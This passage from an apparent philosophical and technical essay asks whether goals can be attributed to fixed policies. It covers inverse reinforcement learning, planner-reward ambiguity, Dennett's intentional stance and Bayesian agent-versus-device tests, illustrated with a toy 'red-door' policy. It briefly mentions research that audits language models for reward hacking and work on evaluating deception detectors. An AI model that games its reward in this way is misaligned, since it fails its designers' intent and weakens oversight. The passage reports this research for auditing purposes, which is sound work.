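Two environments are enough to rule out every reward except a constant one. Let $x = r_{\text{left}} - r_{\text{middle}}$ and $y = r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{middle}}$. In the normal corridor, the policy fits a reward only if $y \ge 0$ and $x \le 0.9y$. With swapped controls, the table still outputs "step right", which now moves the agent left until it reaches the left wall. By symmetry, this requires $x \ge 0$ and $y \le 0.9x$. Together the conditions give $x \le 0.9y \le 0.81x$, so $x$ and $y$ must both be 0, and all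 three cells have the same reward.

An observer who trusted the method would conclude that the agent is indifferent to everything. This doesn't contradict Amin and Singh's result, since they exempt indifferent agents and assume that all others re-optimise. But it is an odd conclusion about an agent that reached the red thing in every ordinary corridor. Retraining the policy in each environment before observing it would avoid this conclusion. The observer would then recover something like the training objective, but from a series of different tables, and so would have learned about the training process and its reward.

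### A planner applied to a reward

A more natural response is that the table still wants the red thing but is mistaken about the controls. People often explain each other's behaviour this way. It requires dropping the assumption of optimal behaviour and inferring the agent's errors along with its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why this is harder than it looks. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but the formal part of its argument applies to any deterministic policy.

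They describe an agent by a pair $(p, R)$ of a planner and a reward. The planner $p$ maps a reward to a policy, and it contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The observer knows $\pi$ completely and wants to find the right pair.

Compatibility alone doesn't restrict the reward at all. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that turns the one into the other, since a planner may ignore its input and always return $\pi$. Observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily help, because $\pi$ can already include what the agent does in all of them. It follows that anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf without further assumptions cannot rule out at least half of the worst possible loss, whatever they do. These are some of the pairs that yield the red-door policy:

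| Planner | Reward | What the pair amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns the table | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the table does | It wants to follow the table |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the table does | It hates following the table and always does what it hates |
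| Competently seeks high reward | 1 for reaching something red | It wants red things |
| Competently seeks low reward | −1 for reaching something red | It wants to avoid red things and always fails |
| Competent, but takes anything red for the door | 1 for reaching the door | It wants the door and is mistaken |

The first three are Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, and the second uses the trivial reward $R_\pi$ from the discussion of behavioural objectives.

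Choosing the simplest compatible pair of planner and reward does not rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three degenerate pairs consists of the policy plus a line or two of code, so all three are within a small constant of the minimum complexity.

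This also weakens the case for penalising complex rewards. If a competent planner and a short goal such as "reach something red" generate a huge policy, then $R_\pi$ has a short program too, which runs that planner on that goal and rewards the action it outputs. $R_\pi$ looks long when it is written as a list with an entry for every observation. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalties on running time, and find that a similar construction works against them.

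Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If the negated planner $-p$ is defined by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, then $(-p, -R)$ produces the same policy as $(p, R)$ and takes hardly any more code. For example, describing an agent as competently seeking red things is about as simple as describing it as perfectly incompetent at avoiding them.

The last step of the argument is that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, rather than equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. A good account of a person has to include the size of each bias in each situation and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It also depends on judgements of rationality that vary between cultures and even within one person. The conjecture is plausible for humans but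 much less convincing for the red-door policy, where "goes straight for it" and "red things" are about as short as the table, so simplicity doesn't decide the matter. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one can always invent a language in which the favoured pair is the single character "0". People don't agree on what makes a language reasonable, which leaves a gap in the argument, but a defender of simplicity doesn't seem able to use that gap without choosing the language to suit the answer.

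### Assumptions and internals

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People often agree when they attribute goals and mistakes to each other, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation. The paper calls these normative assumptions, since they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For the red-door policy, assuming that an agent is usually competent at what it was trained to do would rule out the interpretation that the agent wants to avoid red things and always fails. This assumption would not settle whether the agent wants red things or the door, because it was equally competent at reaching both in training.

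Evidence about a policy's internals could also help identify its reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money, in which case her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win big, in which case her algorithm estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but both algorithms lead her to call. Someone who could read her algorithm would know which reward she had, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. Filan's badly named maze program showed how that assumption can fail.

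This works for the red-door twin because a programmer can find its score in the code and reverse it. The planner is the part of the program that stays the same when the score changes, so the twin really does have a planner.

The table has no score to replace. Its rows fix what $p$ must return for whichever reward the observer assigns to the table, but not what it would return for any other. A planner that ignores rewards fits the frozen table, since no change of reward would affect it. With that planner, however, every reward is compatible with the table. Another candidate for $p$ is the learning algorithm, which is a function from rewards to policies. It returns this table when rewarded for reaching the door, and the table that steps away from red when penalised for reaching it. But the algorithm ran before deployment and is not part of the policy. It would also have returned the same table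 if the reward had been for touching something red. The designers wrote the training reward themselves and don't need IRL to find it.

The third option is that the planner is part of the observer's description, chosen because it makes the behaviour easy to predict. That seems closest to how people talk about such systems, but it changes what the impossibility result means. We naturally think that a human has a right pair, which their behaviour fails to reveal. But the observer already knows both rows of the table and its whole training history, and the pairs are still tied. No fact about the table seems to be missing, so only the observer's purposes and assumptions can break the tie.

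### Recovering rewards from language models

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Sun and van der Schaar (2025), shows that researchers who combine IRL with language models mainly use it to build reward models from human data and then train language models with them. A few groups instead treat a trained model's outputs as the behaviour and ask what reward would explain them.

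In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models to be less toxic by reinforcement learning, using a known reward model that scores toxicity, so that they could compare the inferred reward with it. They then paired non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the original model and fitted a reward that scores the non-toxic text higher. This reward was a single linear layer on top of the base model's frozen internal representations.

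The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues then used these rewards to train fresh copies of the models. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model's probability of a toxic continuation was 12.38% before any reinforcement learning, 6.71% after training on the true reward and 6.15% after training on the recovered one. For the larger model the figures were 23.65%, 22.16% and 22.29%, so neither reward had much effect.

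These results show that the method can produce a usable toxicity score, but they are weaker evidence that it found the model's goal. The pairs were already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, so the method had little opportunity to find a goal unrelated to toxicity. The recovered rewards also agreed with the toxicity labels slightly better than the reward that trained the model did, so accuracy on the labels does not measure closeness to that reward.

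The results also showed this ambiguity. Joselowitz and colleagues fitted sixty reward models, one per round, and compared eight that performed about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The team regards this variety as a strength because a practitioner can choose the version that suits the task. That is reasonable when the reward is needed for training, but less so when the aim is to find out which reward the model has.

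Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on difficult cases. They used four models of at most 410 million parameters, from three families, and collected 20,000 pairs of outputs for each family. Each pair has one output from before the toxicity training and one from after it, both for the same prompt, and the method treats the later one as preferred. This is closer to real attribution because nobody has to sort the outputs by toxicity first. The failure-aware method finds pairs that the fitted reward gets wrong or scores almost equally, then fits a correction to them that requires a wider margin. Patel and colleagues prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of admissible rewards. But any constraint that excludes something does this, and if the true reward scores two outputs almost equally, requiring a wide margin between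 them may exclude the true reward.

The table gives their results for Pythia-410M, using a fitting method that allows for random errors by the agent. F1 and AUC measure how well the inferred reward picks out the preferred outputs, so higher is better. STARC measures the inferred reward's distance from the true reward after removing differences of scale and offset, so lower is better.

| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC |
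|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, failures found with toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, failures found without labels | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version without labels predicts best but is furthest from the true reward. (According to the paper's text, it has the lowest STARC error, but in the reported numbers its error is the highest.) This comparison is important for an auditor, who has no true reward to check against and would naturally choose the method that predicts best. Only the version that used toxicity labels came closer to the true reward than standard IRL.

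Of 10,000 human-labelled comments, the failure-aware reward alone was right on 1,001, and the standard reward alone was right on 457. When Patel and colleagues trained another small model on the recovered rewards, its toxicity fell to about 6% with the failure-aware reward and 9% with the standard one, compared with 4% for the true reward. They note that a reward fitted to this data is specific to toxicity and may miss other preferences the model has learned.

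Two other projects address the remaining ambiguity. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers the reward with a Bayesian method that tracks how uncertain the inference is, then tests that reward by training the model on it. *IR$^3$* (2026) combines IRL with interpretability and searches the recovered reward network for features that indicate reward hacking, meaning that a model has learned to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Because that network is a reconstruction, finding a feature there does not establish that the language model's own computation contains it.

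In the two toxicity studies, the recovered reward predicted how people would label new sentences and roughly how toxic a newly trained model would be. Retraining optimises the reward again to produce a new policy, so it doesn't show what the original frozen model would do in a changed situation. A red-door version of the experiment could test that by training a model on data in which toxicity always occurs with some harmless feature, such as a particular topic, and recovering a reward from its outputs. Researchers could then separate the two features, as with the blue door and the red box, and check whether the reward predicts which of them the original model avoids.

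## The intentional stance and its Bayesian test

Several combinations of planner and reward reproduce both rows of the red-door table. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's work suggests that this should not be surprising. For Dennett, attributing beliefs and goals to a system is a strategy for predicting it, and a system has a goal if the strategy works well on it. The system doesn't have to perform search, so the account also applies to fixed policies. The account needs a standard for "works well", and researchers have since proposed one that an observer can calculate.

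### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the system is made of. In the design stance, we ignore the physics and assume that each part does what it is for. People do this when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside, and their prediction fails if the clock is broken. In the intentional stance, we ignore the design as well and treat the system as a rational agent. We decide which beliefs and desires it should have in its situation, then predict that it will do what is rational given them.

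Dennett holds that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system (quoted in List 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*). In another remark he goes further and calls such a system "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025, *AI Wellbeing*).

The thermostat is the standard borderline case. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives the intentional explanation that the thermostat closed its switch at noon because it wanted the room at 65 degrees, noticed that the room was colder, and believed that closing the switch would help. This predicts the switch correctly, but so does "it closes the switch below 65 degrees". In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) consider the thermostat borderline because the two descriptions are about equally simple. A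 falling stone is an easier case, because someone who says that it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws already explain without mentioning a goal.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter test, which it calls a unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those behaviours, so the goal unifies facts that would otherwise look unrelated. The thermostat seems to do badly on this test, because one mechanism already covers everything it does. The red-door policy does little better, because it approaches red things in only one way and its two rows are mirror images.

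In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that belief is perfectly objective but can be discerned only by taking the intentional stance. His position draws on two opposing views. A realist thinks that whether a person has a particular belief is like whether the person has a virus, an internal fact that an observer can make educated guesses about. An interpretationist thinks it is more like whether the person has style or talent. On Dennett's view, whether a system has a goal can depend on how well a strategy predicts its behavior without being a matter of opinion.

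Dennett illustrates this with a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle but has no concept of belief or desire. An Earthling hears one side of a phone call and predicts that a car will arrive within the hour, carrying two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian can predict this too, but only by tracing every turn the car takes, and is amazed that the Earthling can predict it without doing so. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's conclusion that some patterns in human affairs impose themselves "with great vigor", absorbing physical variations that might as well be random. Dennett's later paper *Real Patterns* explains this in terms of compression. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing, even if no one has thought of that description.

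"It steps towards red" is a real pattern by this standard because it replaces a long list of recorded steps and holds for corridors of any length. But "it falls in a parabola" is a real pattern too, and nobody thinks the stone has a goal. So a real pattern is not enough to attribute a goal, and the intentional description also has to do better than its rivals.

List prefers a more realist version of Dennett's criterion, in which predictive success is evidence of agency but does not define it. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they don't think its existence consists in being a good explanation. Under Dennett's criterion, once we know how well "it wants red things" predicts the red-door policy's behavior, there is nothing further to find out about whether it has that goal. Under List's version, the predictive success could be misleading, and it is weak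 evidence in this case because the two rows explain every step without reference to a goal.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up everything said so far in an enormous table of sensible replies that someone wrote in advance. The machine talks just like an intelligent person, so we can predict it equally well from the intentional stance. If a machine that only looks up replies has no beliefs or goals, then being predictable from the intentional stance is not sufficient for having them.

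This directly challenges attributing goals to policies without search, since the red-door policy is a machine of this kind with two entries. Anyone who thinks Block's machine wants nothing has the same reason to think the red-door policy wants nothing, however reliably it reaches red things.

One reply is that Block's machine could not exist. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider a table of every possible output of the language model GPT-3 for every possible input. It would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. GPT-3 reads up to 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which allows more than $10^{9600}$ full-length inputs, compared with roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Any table that someone could build would have gaps that a questioner could soon find. Smith and colleagues add that there could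 be intermediate systems, which resemble Block's machine to varying degrees.

This reply makes it unlikely that a system with rich and flexible behaviour is just a table. To fit in a real computer, the system must exploit some regularity in the task, which is more than looking things up. But Block can answer that the objection concerns what a goal is, so an imaginary machine is enough. The reply also doesn't help with small policies such as the red-door table, which exists and has no gaps as long as there is exactly one red thing in the corridor.

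Another reply is that the table's intelligence comes from its maker, who had to think of each sensible answer the machine gives. For the red-door policy, the maker is the learning algorithm. The algorithm's search may explain why the policy is competent, but it doesn't identify a goal that predicts what the policy does. The algorithm selected for reaching the door, but when the door is blue, the policy walks to the red box instead. Knowing how the table was made reveals only what Hubinger and colleagues call its purpose.

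A defender of Dennett could also accept that the table has a goal, and say that this sounds absurd only because people expect a goal to be an object in the machine. Smith and colleagues give a more familiar example of a pattern with no matching part. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another. The program need not contain anything that stands for discovered attacks, since each one may come out of a separate tree search, but an opponent can still use the pattern to prepare for them. Accepting that the table has a goal seems the best reply for small policies, though it will not persuade anyone who thinks a goal has to cause the behaviour it explains.

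### Theories that look inside

That last disagreement is an old one in the philosophy of mind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare theories of belief and desire by how much internal structure they require. Interpretationists such as Dennett and Donald Davidson require only that one can interpret the behaviour as rational given the beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that on this view a belief need not correspond to any particular neuron or other internal part. They argue that if this view is correct, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

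Dispositionalists define desire differently but reach similar verdicts. On Robert Stalnaker's version, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, someone desires an outcome if they are inclined to act in ways that would probably produce it if their beliefs were true. The red-door policy then wants red things if it believes the controls work normally. This holds even in the corridor with swapped controls, where the policy walks away from red, because its commands would have taken it to the red thing if the controls had worked normally. But the policy also wants the door if it believes that red things are doors. Stalnaker also defines beliefs in terms of desires, so an observer who can attribute both together ends up with the same ties that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

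Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. With people and animals, observers usually have some idea of either the beliefs or the desires. An animal probably wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so an observer who sees what it does can guess what it believes. Smith and colleagues say that both beliefs and desires are uncertain for language models. Even people's beliefs can be vague. If someone says they left their keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

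Representationalists require more. For them, wanting something means having an internal state that represents it and has the right effects on behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required states that have causal powers and meanings that can be evaluated, and that mostly obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems clearly qualify. Their example is the simulated characters in a virtual town called Smallville. Each character has a text file of memories and aims, which a language model reads to plan the character's day. One character had the aim, written in English, of holding a Valentine's Day party, and went round the town inviting everybody.

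The red-door twin also comes fairly close to meeting Fodor's conditions, because it scores its options by whether they reach red, and that score represents an outcome and determines its choice. The table does not, because although its rows have causal powers, a row that pairs an observation with a step does not represent an outcome. On a representationalist view, the twin may want red things while the table wants nothing, even though they behave identically in ordinary corridors.

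There are also positions in between. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith and colleagues suggest that an explicit representation may be sufficient but not necessary for a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that language models are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A quasi-desire is whatever the interpretationist would call a desire, so one can use the attribution to explain behaviour without deciding whether it is a real desire. For a fixed policy, this wording keeps everything that matters for prediction, and Fodor could accept that the red-door policy quasi-wants red things.

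Interpretationists still have to avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett does this by requiring the intentional explanation to be better than one that treats the system as a physical object or an artefact. To apply this test, an observer needs to state the rival explanation and some way of scoring the two.

### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* provides both. Orseau and colleagues leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description. A device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent is something that pursues a goal in an environment, with occasional errors. Every system fits both kinds of description to some extent, and the question is which of them makes the observed behaviour more probable. They begin with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

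$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}$$

Here $M_d$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the devices under consideration, and $M_g$ is the same average over agents. Averaging prevents either class from being favored just because it contains a description that fits perfectly. A huge class of devices will contain one that fits, but that device has only a tiny share of the prior weight.

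In their experiments, a device chooses its action according to its context. For each context it has an unknown probability of taking each of the $A$ possible actions, and all sets of probabilities are equally likely beforehand. If the device visits context $c$ a total of $T_c$ times and takes action $i$ on $T_{c,i}$ of them, the average works out as

$$M_d=\prod_c \frac{(A-1)!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+A-1)!}$$

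An agent has a goal $u$ and an error rate $\varepsilon$. At each step it takes a best action for its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. The observer first has to solve the environment for each candidate goal, to find out which actions are best, and then averages over every error rate from 0 to 1. Suppose that there is always exactly one best action, and that the agent takes it on $T^+$ of $T$ steps and errs on the other $T^-$. The probability of its actions is then

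$$\pi_u=\left(\frac{1}{A-1}\right)^{T^-}\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}$$

and $M_g$ is the weighted average of this over the goals.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's context is its last move and which of six kinds of cell is in front of it, so there are 24 contexts and about $10^{14}$ deterministic devices. There are only four goals, one for each balloon. The researchers steered the triangle and asked which description the observer should prefer. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so lower is better and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

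| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

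The odds favour the agent description by about 940 to 1 for the direct route and by nearly 100,000 to 1 for the clumsy route to the blue balloon. Orseau and colleagues think the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon makes up for the wasted steps. The change of balloon counts as agency only because, for this run, they let the agent switch goals, with a probability that falls over time. Without switching, the agent's score is 92.14 and the device description is favoured.

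Circling and wall-following strongly favour the device. Orseau and colleagues note that saying the wall-follower wants to avoid walls is less tempting once one sees how simple its reactive rule is. But the experiment included only the four balloons as possible goals, so it showed that the wall-follower isn't trying to reach a balloon without testing whether it wants to avoid walls.

In the random run, assigning each move a probability of one quarter would score 138.6, which beats both descriptions. The method still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because it allows only two options, agent or device. The maximum-entropy measure of MacDermott and colleagues avoids this forced choice by comparing a goal with random behaviour.

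The calculation does not depend on whether the system performs search. Orseau and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which combined a tree search with a policy network that suggests moves. The policy network plays at a high level even without the tree search. It is entirely reactive, and a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the description "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. On this account, a system with no internal search can still strongly invite the intentional stance.

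The example seems right, though it is less clear-cut than the gridworld. A short goal is useful for prediction only if the observer can work out what it implies. A computer can find the best move for every goal in a small grid, but doing so on a full-size Go board would take far too much computation. People who predict the network's moves by assuming that it wants to win must therefore rely on their own approximate knowledge of good moves, and the Bayesian calculation would also need an approximation.

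### Ten steps towards red

The red-door policy is small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose that an observer records ten steps in ordinary corridors, five with red on the left and five with red on the right. All ten go towards red. The device model has two contexts, one for each side, and two actions. Each context contributes $5!/6!=1/6$, so

$$M_d=\frac16\times\frac16=\frac1{36}$$

The goal "reach red" makes every one of the ten steps a best action. With $T=T^+=10$, the formula for agents gives $M_g=1/11$. The probability that the policy is an agent is therefore

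$$\frac{1/11}{1/11+1/36}=\frac{36}{47}\approx 0.77$$

The goal model predicts the policy's steps better because it connects the two sides. An observer using it who sees the policy step towards red on the left will expect the same on the right, whereas an observer using the two-context model has to learn each side separately. This advantage grows with more data. After a hundred steps, fifty on each side, the probability of agency is 0.96, even though the extra ninety steps only repeat earlier behaviour.

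Now let the device language include the action "step towards red". The two contexts merge into one, the policy takes the same action all ten times, and $M_d$ rises to $1/11$. The probability of agency falls to exactly 0.5. Other reasonable choices by the observer give other answers for the same ten steps:

| Device description | Goals considered | $M_d$ | $M_g$ | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns each side separately | Reach red | 1/36 | 1/11 | 0.77 |
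| Learns each side separately | Reach red, avoid red, go left, go right | 1/36 | 0.046 | 0.62 |
| Has "towards red" as an action | Reach red | 1/11 | 1/11 | 0.50 |
| The two-row table, already known | Reach red | 1 | 1/11 | 0.08 |

The table's last row is for an observer who has read the policy's parameters and so predicts every step with certainty. That observer would predict the policy's steps less well from the goal than from the policy's own rule.

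The calculation also does not determine which goal the agent has. If the goal is "avoid red", all ten steps are errors, so $T^+=0$ and the probability of these steps is again $1/11$. An observer who considers these two goals and weights them equally will still assign probability 0.77 to the policy being an agent, but will be evenly split on whether it seeks red or avoids it. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's negated planner again, and it arises because the uniform prior on error rates treats an agent that always errs as just as likely as one that never does.

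Suppose the observer instead assumes that agents err at most half the time, with every rate in that range equally likely. "Reach red" then becomes 2,047 times as probable as "avoid red", while the probability of agency stays at 0.77. So a mild assumption of competence is enough to choose between a goal and its opposite. (The problem is less severe in the gridworld. An agent with one best move out of four has three ways to err at each step, so "always errs" spreads its probability over many routes.)

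Observations under different conditions would help more than further ordinary steps. Smith and colleagues discuss a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may understand what its owner will think, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that suggests a conditioned response. Swapping the controls is a similar test for the red-door policy. Suppose ten more steps follow with the controls swapped, again five on each side, and the policy issues the same commands as before, so it now moves away from red.

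The device that learns each side separately predicts this behavior well, with $M_d=1/121$ for all twenty steps. An agent that wants red things and knows how the controls work would get ten steps right and ten wrong, so $M_g=1/3{,}879{,}876$ and the probability of agency falls to about 0.00003. But *Agents and Devices* allows an agent's model of its environment to be imperfect. If the agent believes throughout that the controls are normal, all twenty commands are best actions given that belief, and $M_g=1/21$. The probability of agency is then 0.85, higher than before the swap.

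An agent that kept this belief while watching itself move the wrong way would be odd, and an observer could reasonably give such agents little prior weight. Orseau and colleagues do describe agents that learn about their environment from experience, and such an agent would soon change its commands, but the red-door policy never does. Proponents of causal definitions of agency object to comparing descriptions at all, because for them the central question is whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects.

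The method's dependence on language is deliberate. The subtitle of *Agents and Devices* describes its definition as relative, and Orseau and colleagues say that the probability includes the observer's biases and background knowledge. Some comparisons are still fairer than others. The goal "reach red" uses the concept of red, so it seems wrong to deny that concept to the device. In a corridor, a device that has the concept predicts behaviour exactly as well as the goal does. In a maze, the device rule "step towards red" predicts that the policy will get stuck behind the first wall, while "reach red" predicts that it will go round. A policy that had learned the way round would then look like an agent because the goal predicts its path better than the rule does, and not just because of the observer's vocabulary, even if it had memorised every turn.

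The gridworld comparison was not fair in this sense. The devices could sense only what was directly in front of them and which way they had last moved, while the calculation for the agents used the triangle's exact position and a solved map. A device that could sense the direction of the magenta balloon might have matched the goal on at least part of the straight route.

Orseau and colleagues describe a version of the test that considers every computable device, giving a device whose shortest description takes $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. The observer no longer has to choose which devices to include, but still has to choose the language for describing them. The devices include programs that interpret goals and plan for them, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of such an interpreter. In a language where the interpreter took a single bit, the probability of agency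 could never exceed two thirds. In a more ordinary language, the interpreter is long and the limit hardly matters.

They also consider a prior that penalizes devices for computing time, so running the interpreter incurs a large penalty. This creates the opposite problem. Agents are not penalized for the time they spend planning, so if any device can be represented as an agent, everything may look like one. To compensate, they propose giving a goal of length $\ell$ a weight of $2^{-2\ell}$. Doubling the exponent is a sensible correction, but no measurement of the system could show whether it is the right size.

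### Behaving as if

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, take a more permissive approach that they call "as-if" agency. Researchers disagree about whether thermostats and guided torpedoes are agents or only behave like agents in some ways. McGregor and colleagues do not take a side. They say a theory of the sense in which a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent is worth having even if it is not one. They look for every goal and set of beliefs that one could consistently attribute to a system.

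Their observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, as someone with a frozen policy's parameters does. The observer imagines an environment that receives the system's actions, returns sensor readings, and produces a success signal the system can't see. The system's supposed goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. If its policy is optimal for this goal, the imagined environment is a permissible attribution of beliefs and desires to the system. This environment need not resemble the system's real surroundings. Inverse reinforcement learning usually keeps the environment fixed and varies the reward, whereas this approach varies both together.

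With this much freedom, every system has at least a trivial interpretation. McGregor and colleagues also prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some imagined environment if and only if it is deterministic. For the red-door policy, imagine a world in which each step that agrees with the table has an even chance of bringing success, and the first step that disagrees makes success impossible from then on. Only a policy that always follows the table is certain to succeed eventually. This interpretation turns the trivial reward $R_\pi$ into a belief, attributed to the policy, that it must do exactly what it does. A policy that randomises can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do just as well.

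Attributions also have to make sense over time. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an attribution is permissible now, an updated version of it will be permissible after the next observation. The update is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, except that the system must reason as if it has not yet succeeded, even though it may have. Suppose an agent succeeds on its first step with probability 0.9 and enters situation X. Otherwise it fails and enters situation Y, and it can't tell X from Y. Action A would bring a further success in X, and action B would bring the first success in Y. Since only one success counts, the agent should choose B, although it is probably in X. An observer who updated the agent's beliefs without considering its goal would expect A.

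Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, apply a similar idea to a system's internal states. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world.) They assume that the observer knows the machine's internal workings. An interpretation assigns to each internal state a probability distribution over some hidden state of the world, which is what the machine supposedly believes when it is in that state. It is consistent if two conditions hold:

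- When an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the new belief is the one that Bayes' rule gives for the old belief and that input.
- In every internal state, the machine's output is the optimal action for the belief and the attributed reward.

The red-door policy passes the test. It can be treated as a machine with two internal states, which record the side on which it last saw red. In one interpretation, the hidden state is the side where a treat lies, each treat appears at random, and red always marks the treat's side. Seeing red on the left then makes the machine certain that the treat is on the left, so stepping left is optimal if its goal is to get the treat. In another, the hidden state is the side where a predator lies, and red always marks the opposite side. Seeing red on the left then makes the machine certain that the predator is on the right, so stepping left is optimal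 if its goal is to escape. Both interpretations are consistent, and neither the treat nor the predator has to exist.

Biehl and Virgo stress that a consistent interpretation need not be correct. Consistency depends only on the machine, so swapping the controls can't refute either interpretation. Even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences a hidden state of the world. They contrast their test, which checks only whether the physical dynamics allow an agent's beliefs and goals, with the method of *Agents and Devices*, which compares how well two stances predict.

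Orseau and colleagues assume well-defined classes of agents and non-agents and ask which class a behaviour came from. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) go further and question whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents in this way, even in principle. If every deterministic policy is the unique best way to pursue some goal, then being optimal for a goal can't set agents apart from other systems.

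The theorem rules out a test that checks only whether some goal fits. But Orseau and colleagues calculate how probable the behaviour is under a weighted set of goals, so their method can still give a definite answer if the observer gives the trivial goals little or no weight. In the gridworld they did this by allowing only four goals. The two groups seem to disagree less than the criticism suggests, since both treat agency as a description that an observer chooses, and *Agents and Devices* assesses how good that choice is.

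McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't answer that question. It leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others, and they doubt that anyone would gain much by attributing to a real agent the belief that it must act exactly as it does. The framework also can't distinguish two beliefs that describe the same state of the world, such as the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits and the belief that the square of their number is 49. In a world where the only red thing is a door, "it wants the red thing" and "it wants the door" are therefore the same attribution.

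They suspect that the answer is bounded rationality, which means judging a policy only against others with the same limits on memory or randomness. That may help with larger systems, but it doesn't help in the corridor. Only four tables are possible there. Each is the unique best way to pursue one of four goals (reaching red, avoiding red, going left or going right), and these goals are about equally short.

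## Measuring how well a goal predicts a policy

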